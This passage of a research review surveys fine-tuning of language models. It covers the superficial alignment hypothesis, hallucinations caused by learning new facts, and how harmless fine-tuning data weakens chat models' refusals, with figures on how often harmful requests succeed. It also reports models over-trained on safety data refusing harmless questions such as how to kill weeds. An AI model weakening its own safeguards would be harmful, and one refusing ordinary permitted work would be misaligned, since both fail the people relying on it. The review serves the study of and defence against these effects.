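LIMA's 1,000 examples and the small sets of reasoning traces in s1 and LIMO support the prediction about data. LoRA supports the prediction about parameters, since it can match full fine-tuning while training less than 1% as many parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) looks for the smallest number of trained parameters that still improves a model's performance in mathematics.

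Zhao, Gong and colleagues found that the base and fine-tuned versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 represented text in almost the same way until the last few layers. But with the 7B version, applying LoRA only to the middle layers gave a GSM8K score of 37.5%, against 28% for standard LoRA. So the layers that normally change most are not always the most useful to train.

### Which words change?

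*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested the hypothesis by comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions token by token. The fine-tuned model answers a question. At each position in that answer, the base model then receives the question and the answer so far, and ranks all possible next tokens. If it ranks the fine-tuned model's token first, fine-tuning made no difference to the choice of token at that position.

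Over 1,000 prompts, the base model's first choice matched 77.7% of the fine-tuned model's tokens, and 92.2% were among its top three. Most of the remaining tokens, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "Remember", affected style or safety. In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were all the base model's first choices. The two models differed less towards the end of an answer than at the start.

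This is good evidence that the base model holds much of the knowledge in the answers, but weaker evidence that the difference between the models is trivial, because the base model always continues text that the fine-tuned model has written. Once an answer has started well, many of the following words are easy to predict. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but finding the other 5% could be very complicated.

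Lin and colleagues then tried to produce the same effect with a prompt alone. Their method, URIAL, puts a 1,011-token prompt before the user's request, containing a description of a helpful assistant and three solved examples. The example answers open by engaging with the question, give numbered points where suitable, and end with a short summary. One of them declines a request for ways to torture a friend who stole money but still offers advice.

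GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary prompts for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded answers to 200 harmful ones for safety. These are the averages over all six qualities, from 1 to 5:

| Base model | Request in a simple template | URIAL prompt | Developer's fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
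| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

The style of the prompt greatly affected the scores. With plainly written examples and no description of the assistant, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18. But the URIAL examples demonstrate the qualities that GPT-4 was grading, such as depth and engagement, so the scores may exaggerate how closely prompting matched fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues also found the base models weak at programming and mathematics, and say that these tasks may still require fine-tuning.

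### Following instructions without learning from any

Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned models on the answers from LIMA's training set without the instructions, a method they call response tuning. The training data shows what good answers look like but not which request each one belongs to.

On AlpacaEval with the length correction, response-tuned Llama 2 7B had a win rate of 43.3% against the same model trained on LIMA's full pairs. The base model without fine-tuning had a win rate of 2.4%. Llama 2's pre-training data might have included instruction examples, which would make the result less surprising, so the group repeated the test with OLMo 7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any. The response-tuned model's win rate was almost the same, at 43.7%.

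The base model must therefore already connect requests with suitable answers. To test this directly, the group gave models an instruction from the Alpaca data and checked whether they gave its real answer a higher probability than an answer to another instruction. Base Llama 2 7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. A base model can rank answers correctly and still never produce one, because it gives a higher probability to text that isn't an answer, such as another question.

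The group next trained models on a single narrow task and tested them on general requests. The table gives win rates against the model trained on LIMA:

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

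When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems explained the names in prose. Only the chess data failed to help, and the model trained on it answered almost everything with a list of moves.

Finally, the group adjusted the output of the base Llama 2 7B model with three rules instead of training it. One rule makes the end marker steadily more likely as the answer grows, another penalises repeated words, and the third changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, the third rule makes "I" less likely, because base models often use it to begin a mistaken refusal. The program multiplies the base model's probabilities by the rules' adjustments and rescales the results to add up to 1. With all three rules, the win rate was 24.4%, and removing any one lowered it to between 10% and 16%.

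None of the rules contains information about how to answer a question, so the result strongly supports the idea that base models need only a small change to start answering. The answers were still poor. Hewitt and colleagues give three of them and say that only one, an explanation of kickball, was really good. A win rate of 24.4% against a 7B model trained on 1,000 examples is also far from matching a commercial assistant.

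### Where prompting falls short

If fine-tuning only selects a format, a good prompt should do nearly as well. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more base models, using MT-Bench. They compared it with the versions that the models' developers had fine-tuned. First answers and follow-ups have separate scores:

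| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, fine-tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first answer, URIAL matched fine-tuning only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, two of the models in the original study. It did worse on the follow-up in every case, partly because its examples are all single exchanges. Extending them to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, but the fine-tuned version scored 7.73.

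The developers' versions were trained on far more than three examples, and often had preference training too, so the group also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same data. With Mistral 7B v0.2, the two were about equal on first answers up to 50 examples. Beyond that, fine-tuning kept improving, while prompting had levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better for small sets, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to catch up. Fine-tuning was better on follow-ups with both models, even though its training examples, like those in the prompts, were single exchanges.

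Some of URIAL's success did not depend on its examples. Lin and colleagues had set the models to choose the most likely token at each step, with a penalty on repetition. With these settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without a prompt and 7.00 with URIAL. When the group varied the other settings and kept the penalty fixed, the base model's score depended most on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

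Another test is consistent with the response-tuning result. When the group kept URIAL's example answers but deleted the questions, Mistral's score hardly changed, at 6.94. The score fell to 5.90 when they kept only the questions, and to 5.04 when they paired each question with the wrong answer.

Prompting is therefore a good substitute for fine-tuning on a few dozen examples, but not for the training behind a current assistant. This does not refute the hypothesis, because the base model could have an ability that no prompt tried so far has brought out.

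### Reasoning keeps improving

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from tasks with checkable answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples, one task at a time. They fitted the scores to a power law, P = aD^(1/b), where P is the score and D is the number of examples. A smaller b means that extra data raises the score by a larger proportion.

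These are the scores that the fitted curves give for Llama 3 8B, calculated from the published values of a and b:

| Task and training data | b | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.66 | 36% | 48% | 62% (7,500) |
| Questions needing several steps (SubQA) | 7.77 | 21% | 28% | 32% (2,700) |
| Programming | 23.43 | 33% | 36% | 40% (10,000) |
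| Following precise instructions (Conifer) | 11.90 | 46% | 56% | 64% (5,000) |
| Following precise instructions (Dolly) | 21.12 | 38% | 43% | 49% (15,000) |

Doubling the data gives a relative increase of about 9.5% in the mathematics score but only 3% in the programming score. The two instruction-following rows use the same test, but the Conifer requests contain detailed constraints like those in the test. A thousand Conifer examples gave a better result than all 15,000 Dolly examples.

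The score also depends on the base model. The curve for Llama 3 70B reaches about 69% in mathematics at 1,000 examples, higher than the 8B model's score after training on all 7,500.

To see what the extra examples taught, the group had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes continued to fall. So a few examples do teach the format, consistent with the hypothesis, but fine-tuning does more than that.

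The group then trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and, separately, on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The GSM8K-trained model solved 46.5% of the GSM8K test problems, and the LIMA-trained model solved 14.7%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the other model's 0.24% of the time. Judging the answers by their assistant style would have made LIMA's examples look like the better mathematics training. Much of the original support for the hypothesis came from preference judgments like these.

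Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after the cut-off date of Llama 3 8B's pre-training data and wrote two questions about each. A direct question might ask which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the harder version asks who that artist's father is. Before learning the events, one copy of the model had trained on multi-step questions that contained no new facts:

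| Model | Direct questions, before and after learning the events | Two-step questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% → 65% | 12% → 37% |
| Trained on multi-step questions first | 32% → 81% | 27% → 55% |

Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model at least a hundred facts. But the model trained on multi-step questions could answer 32% of the direct questions before it had seen the events, so some answers were probably guessable or already in the pre-training data. The original hypothesis is also qualified by "almost entirely", so learning a hundred facts through fine-tuning doesn't contradict it.

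*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) changes only the model's last step, which turns its internal numbers into token probabilities. This change alone made answers safer and less toxic, but the model still scored lower than the fully trained model on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

Neither study settles whether the base model lacked the ability. A steady rise in mathematics scores could mean that training teaches the model new methods, or that it gradually makes the model more reliable at using methods it already has. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both readings, writing that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

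### Measuring adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute persists because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats" precisely. They replace these terms with the amount of information a model must be given to reach a certain score, which both sides can estimate.

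A task T consists of possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring the outputs. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, and an output scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The task's complexity at a target score δ is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that score. If the program can also use the weights θ of a trained model (its parameters), the definition becomes

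C(T, δ | θ) = min {length(P) : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ}

The model's weights don't count towards the program's length. Without a language model, a program that solves 70% of school mathematics problems would presumably be very long, since it would have to interpret English and plan a solution. With the right model, it might only need to load the weights and add a short prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that access to a pre-trained model makes many complex tasks simple, meaning that a short program can do them.

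The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a particular string. It also puts the three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis on one scale, because a training set, an adapter and a prompt can each become part of a program:

| Method | What the program stores | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Compressed examples | Decompresses them, fine-tunes the model on them, then answers |
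| Adapter | The added LoRA parameters | Attaches them to the model, then answers |
| Prompt | A compressed prompt | Places it before each question, then answers |

The group compresses text with the model itself. In arithmetic coding, a token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. This is the training loss measured in bits, so examples that the model already predicts well take up little space. The program updates the model after each batch of examples and uses the updated model to decompress the next batch.

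Adapters usually take more space. The group stored ordinary LoRA parameters at 16 bits each, so the 4.2 million parameters of a small adapter for LLaMA 7B would take about 67 million bits, or 8.4 megabytes. It also used a version of LoRA that learns how many bits each part of the adapter needs.

The length of a program includes its Python script but not standard software libraries. The scripts range from 2,080 to 8,376 bits.

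### How short are the programs?

The group tested SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3. Without adaptation, the three pre-trained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. Some of the results with adaptation were:

| Pre-trained model | Task | Program size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
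| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3 | GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% |

For Olmo 3 32B, the program's 4,358 bits include the script. The script for prompts takes 3,704 bits and the one for training examples takes 2,832, while the LoRA script alone would exceed the total. So at most about 1,500 bits, or 190 bytes, are specific to mathematics. A program 275 times longer scored only 6.2 points higher, and even larger programs did not improve on that substantially.

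A control experiment shows that the ability comes from the model. When Olmo 3 7B had randomly initialised weights instead of pre-trained ones, the best program scored 1.1% on GSM8K.

Prompts generally gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. This matches the finding that prompting levels off after a few dozen examples while fine-tuning keeps improving.

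SmolLM3 looks very different, since its score levelled off only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion parameters, and storing each at 16 bits takes roughly 48 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes, so a program of this size contains a complete replacement for the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues give the size of the GSM8K training data as about 30 million bits. In principle, a program over a thousand times shorter could store that data, repeat the same training and arrive at the same weights. The 6 gigabyte figure therefore probably reflects the programs the group tried more than how much SmolLM3 had to learn.

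After post-training, which includes the developers' own instruction training, the models needed much shorter programs. For both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) had little effect on the score. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes high scores possible and post-training makes them easy to reach.

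The training data does not support such a clear division. The developers of both models had included examples related to GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, which the group acknowledges could explain part of the effect. The pre-trained versions also date from the end of the first training stage. SmolLM3 was trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training, so some of the improvement may have come from that additional training.

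### An answer to both sides

The definition includes the target score, so the small-data results and the rising curves no longer contradict each other. Olmo 3 32B can reach 72.2% with half a kilobyte of added information, and a much higher score may still require far more. Supporters of the hypothesis had been looking at scores that require little added information, while Raghavendra and colleagues had been looking at higher scores that require more.

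Vergara-Browne and colleagues also argue that knowledge can be superficial even when changing the model's last step cannot bring it out. When they trained only that step, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. Other methods reached higher scores with less information, so the GSM8K gap in the 2025 study does not necessarily mean that the base model lacked the ability.

This reconciliation has two drawbacks. The group declines to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for adaptation to count as superficial. The new version also no longer includes the claim that fine-tuning teaches mainly format. A short program can add knowledge rather than style, because a fact the model has never seen, such as the name of a singer, can take only a few dozen bits.

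No procedure can calculate task complexity exactly, so every figure is an upper bound, the length of the shortest program found so far. Finding a short program proves that a task needs little added information, but failing to find one proves nothing, because one may still exist. These experiments can therefore support the hypothesis but cannot refute it. The group also cannot measure how much a model contributes to a task, because that would require the length of the shortest program that works without a model.

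Program length also does not show how much data a developer needs, because it excludes the work of finding the program. An adapter trained on 395,000 examples adds only its own size to the program length.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure based on the course of training instead. They point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before fine-tuning, because the model fails the task in both cases. Their measure adds up, over the first pass through the data, how much higher the loss on each new example is than the finished model's average loss on test examples:

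EDL = Σᵢ [loss on example i before training on it − final test loss]

Suppose the final test loss is 1 bit per example. If the loss is 3 bits for the first ten examples and 1 bit after that, the total loss above the final level is 20 bits, as one might expect when a few examples bring out an existing ability. If the loss instead falls steadily from 3 bits to 1 over a thousand examples, the total is about 1,000 bits, which looks more like teaching a new ability. Random labels give a total near zero, because memorising them does not help with new examples. The paper develops these ideas with proofs and toy models. A new skill that the test examples rarely require adds little to the total, so a low total does not rule out new learning.

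## What can a small fine-tuning run damage?

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at recalling facts it already knew, and it can make a chat model more willing to answer harmful requests. The price of training reflects neither harm, and a model's win rate can rise while both get worse. The drop in Natural Questions accuracy after broad imitation of ChatGPT and AlpaGasus's lower MMLU score may reflect lost knowledge, but answer format or shorter training could also explain them. Controlled experiments give clearer evidence.

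### Facts the model does not know

Suppose a training example asks where a place called Benedict is and gives the answer "Hubbard County". If the base model never learned this in pre-training, it can lower the loss only by memorising the answer. Many researchers suspected that such examples also teach the model a broader habit of answering questions when it doesn't know the answer.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, with short questions about people, places and works. They asked each question with ten prompts, each containing four randomly chosen solved examples. For every prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, then sorted the questions into four categories:

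| Category | Most likely answer | Sampled answers | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | – | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | – | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

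The group fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of facts the model didn't already know. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pre-training.

The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown examples did almost no harm. By 50 epochs the model had memorised the whole training set, and the more unknown examples the set contained, the more accuracy it had lost. Training sets from a single category show this most clearly:

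| Training examples | All test questions: best epoch | All: 50 epochs | Highly known questions: best epoch | Highly known: 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After memorising only unknown facts, the model missed 44% of the questions it had originally answered correctly with every prompt. Training on facts it recalled less reliably gave a higher overall score than training on the facts it recalled best, because the model learned to recall other facts it had been unreliable on.

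Across all the mixtures, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned so far, and U is the same share for unknown examples. In a half-and-half mixture, learning all the unknown examples raises U from 0 to 0.5 and lowers accuracy by about 4 points. The measured fall was from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on seven types of question that were absent from the training data, so learning where places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to guess.

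They tried three remedies. Stopping at the best epoch avoided most of the damage, and so did removing the unknown examples. The third was to keep those examples but change their answers to "I don't know". With the half-and-half mixture, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Compared with the model trained on the real answers, it gave somewhat fewer correct answers (36% of all questions instead of 43%) and far fewer wrong ones (22% instead of 57%).

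### Is guessing the whole explanation?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect on three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. They trained each model on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it did not know, then tested it on other facts it knew well. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy finished at 96%.

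Kaplan and colleagues doubt that guessing is the main cause, because all unknown facts should then do similar damage. Instead, invented facts about places with realistic names did more damage as their number grew, while a million facts about random identifiers did almost none. After learning that a fictional "Bergadena" is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. They conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts that the model represents in a similar way. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports the related finding that newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

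This is good evidence that interference matters, but guessing may matter too. The test covered only facts the model could reliably recall, and a tendency to guess would do the most harm on questions the model cannot answer.

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples and tested it on facts that the training set did not include. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with two remedies. One trains only the attention layers. The other, self-distillation, saves a copy of the model early in training and adds a penalty to the loss:

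L = L(task) + λ × KL(earlier copy, current model)

The KL term measures how far the current model's token probabilities have moved from those of the earlier copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Factual accuracy at the end | Change from the best accuracy in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
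| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

The win rate does not reflect the lost facts. However, ordinary fine-tuning caused only a modest net drop in factual accuracy, 2.6 points from the starting level. The group measured win rates at the fourth epoch and factual accuracy at the end of training, so stopping at the fourth epoch might have reduced the loss. Training only the attention layers suits a developer who does not need to add facts, since a model trained this way learned only 1% of the new facts in the earlier experiment. With self-distillation, the model learned nearly as many as with ordinary fine-tuning.

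### Borrowed phrases and padded answers

A model can also reuse parts of its training answers where they do not belong. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, using base models fine-tuned on sets such as Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly. When asked what causes the northern lights, a model trained on Dolly described where to see them, following a training example on the same subject. Another model, asked about the largest and shortest words in English, reused material from training answers about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

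Four experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the models' answers and looked for related training examples. They traced 87% of 1,000 such phrases to the training data after full fine-tuning, but only 13.9% of 500 after LoRA. These matches are partly subjective, because a large dataset contains something related to almost any topic. But this affects both methods, so it cannot easily explain such a large difference.

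GPT-4 also rated models trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples as more factual and useful than models fully fine-tuned on 326,000. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning degrades knowledge, but their settings may have exaggerated the damage. For the Alpaca data, those settings imply about four times as many updates as Stanford used, at two and a half times the learning rate. Ghosh and colleagues also used the same learning rate for both methods, although Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning.

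A judge may prefer a model trained on long answers, but such training can also encourage the model to make up facts. A LLaMA 2 model trained on LIMA's examples often began with correct facts, then invented others to fill out its answer. When Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's answers and trained the model on those instead, its answers had less depth but scored higher for factuality and helpfulness.

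### Weaker refusals in chat models

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data is harmless. Base models generally haven't had this training, so if LLaMA complies with a harmful request after fine-tuning on Alpaca, it is probably because it was never trained to refuse.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instruction data for one epoch. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade each response from 1 to 5 for harm. The share of responses with the worst grade rose in every case:

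| Chat model | Training set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

These increases are far too large to be due to chance. Most responses still did not get the worst grade, so the training weakened the refusals without removing them.

Fine-tuning on a thousand harmless examples can be enough to make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 harmless requests based on Alpaca. In some versions, every request asked for the same format, such as a list or a poem. All the versions increased compliance with harmful requests, and the increase was sharpest when a harmful request used the same format as the training set. Varied formats did the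 least damage. A uniform style, which LIMA aimed for in its answers, may therefore carry a risk if developers apply it to the requests as well.

LoRA does not reliably prevent fine-tuning from making a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that both Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K.

### Why refusals are fragile

A fine-tuned model may still recognise harmful requests after it has stopped refusing them. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning models that take spoken input suppressed refusals but left the detection of harmful content intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts a mechanism that directs harmful requests to a refusal. It also lists rival explanations, including aggressive training settings and a few unusual examples that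 pull the model away from its safety training.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical account. They divide the change in a model's safety into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current state. In the simplest case, the rebound is

R = −a × Σpᵢ² + (1 − a) × Σqᵢ²

Here a is the probability that the response will be safe. The probability that the next token is i is pᵢ for responses that turn out safe and qᵢ for those that turn out unsafe. A negative R pushes the model back towards unsafe responses.

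Suppose a is 0.9 and Σqᵢ² is 0.1. R is then −0.89 if every refusal begins with the same token (Σpᵢ² = 1) and −0.08 if ten opening tokens are equally likely (Σpᵢ² = 0.1). The theory therefore predicts that refusals are easier to undo when they all begin the same way.

To test this, Huang and colleagues taught base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to refuse, using safety data that ranged from one fixed template to many styles. Later training on Alpaca eroded the refusals faster when the safety data had been less varied. In other experiments, models that had lost the effect of safety training relearned it faster than they had first learned it. The results fit the theory, although the researchers could not measure the two forces directly. Commercial chat models usually have more elaborate safety training, so they may respond differently.

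### Which remedies protect refusals?

The best-tested remedy is to add a few harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues tested this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) on base models fine-tuned with 20,000 Alpaca examples. Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the set, made the models substantially safer with no significant loss on standard benchmarks. Models trained on too many safety examples refused harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

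The same kind of data has had mixed success in chat models. Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca and reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-grade responses from 31.8% to 21.8%. Using 1,000 examples did no better (22.1%), and the rate remained far above the original 5.5%.

Xiao and colleagues got better results with only 50 safety examples, drawn from Bianchi and colleagues' data. They also tried rewriting these examples to match the style of the training requests. The table gives the change in the share of harmful requests that succeeded, in percentage points:

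| Chat model | Training set | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Style-matched safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Dolly | +29.5 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| | Alpaca | +17.8 | +4.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | +41.6 | −3.7 | −4.5 |
| | Alpaca | +4.8 | −0.8 | −4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Dolly | +33.8 | −5.2 | −5.8 |
| | Alpaca | −0.3 | −4.5 | −5.7 |

When models were fine-tuned on Dolly, ordinary safety examples protected against harmful requests almost as well as style-matched ones. Matching the style mattered more when every training request had the same format. After Llama 3.1 was fine-tuned on 10,000 requests for poems, the success rate of harmful requests in that format rose by 39.4 points with no safety examples and by 16.6 points with ordinary ones, but fell by 1.5 points with style-matched ones.

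Training on Dolly without safety examples also raised all three models' length-controlled win rates, by 1.7 to 6.5 points, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen an improvement.

Gemma 3 dates from 2025, so the Dolly result shows that newer chat models can still lose their refusals. The Alpaca result did not recur in Gemma 3. Xiao and colleagues had replaced Alpaca's answers with GPT-4o's, so either the new answers or the newer model could be the reason. Neither they nor Kaplan and colleagues tested a model released in 2026.

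Training for fewer epochs does more to preserve a model's factual knowledge than its refusals of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues found that extra epochs on Alpaca did not necessarily make responses more harmful, perhaps because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 examples, the damage was already becoming prominent before the first epoch ended. Lower learning rates and larger batches generally did less harm in Qi and colleagues' tests. They recommend retesting a model's safety after fine-tuning, because its original safety training may no longer hold.
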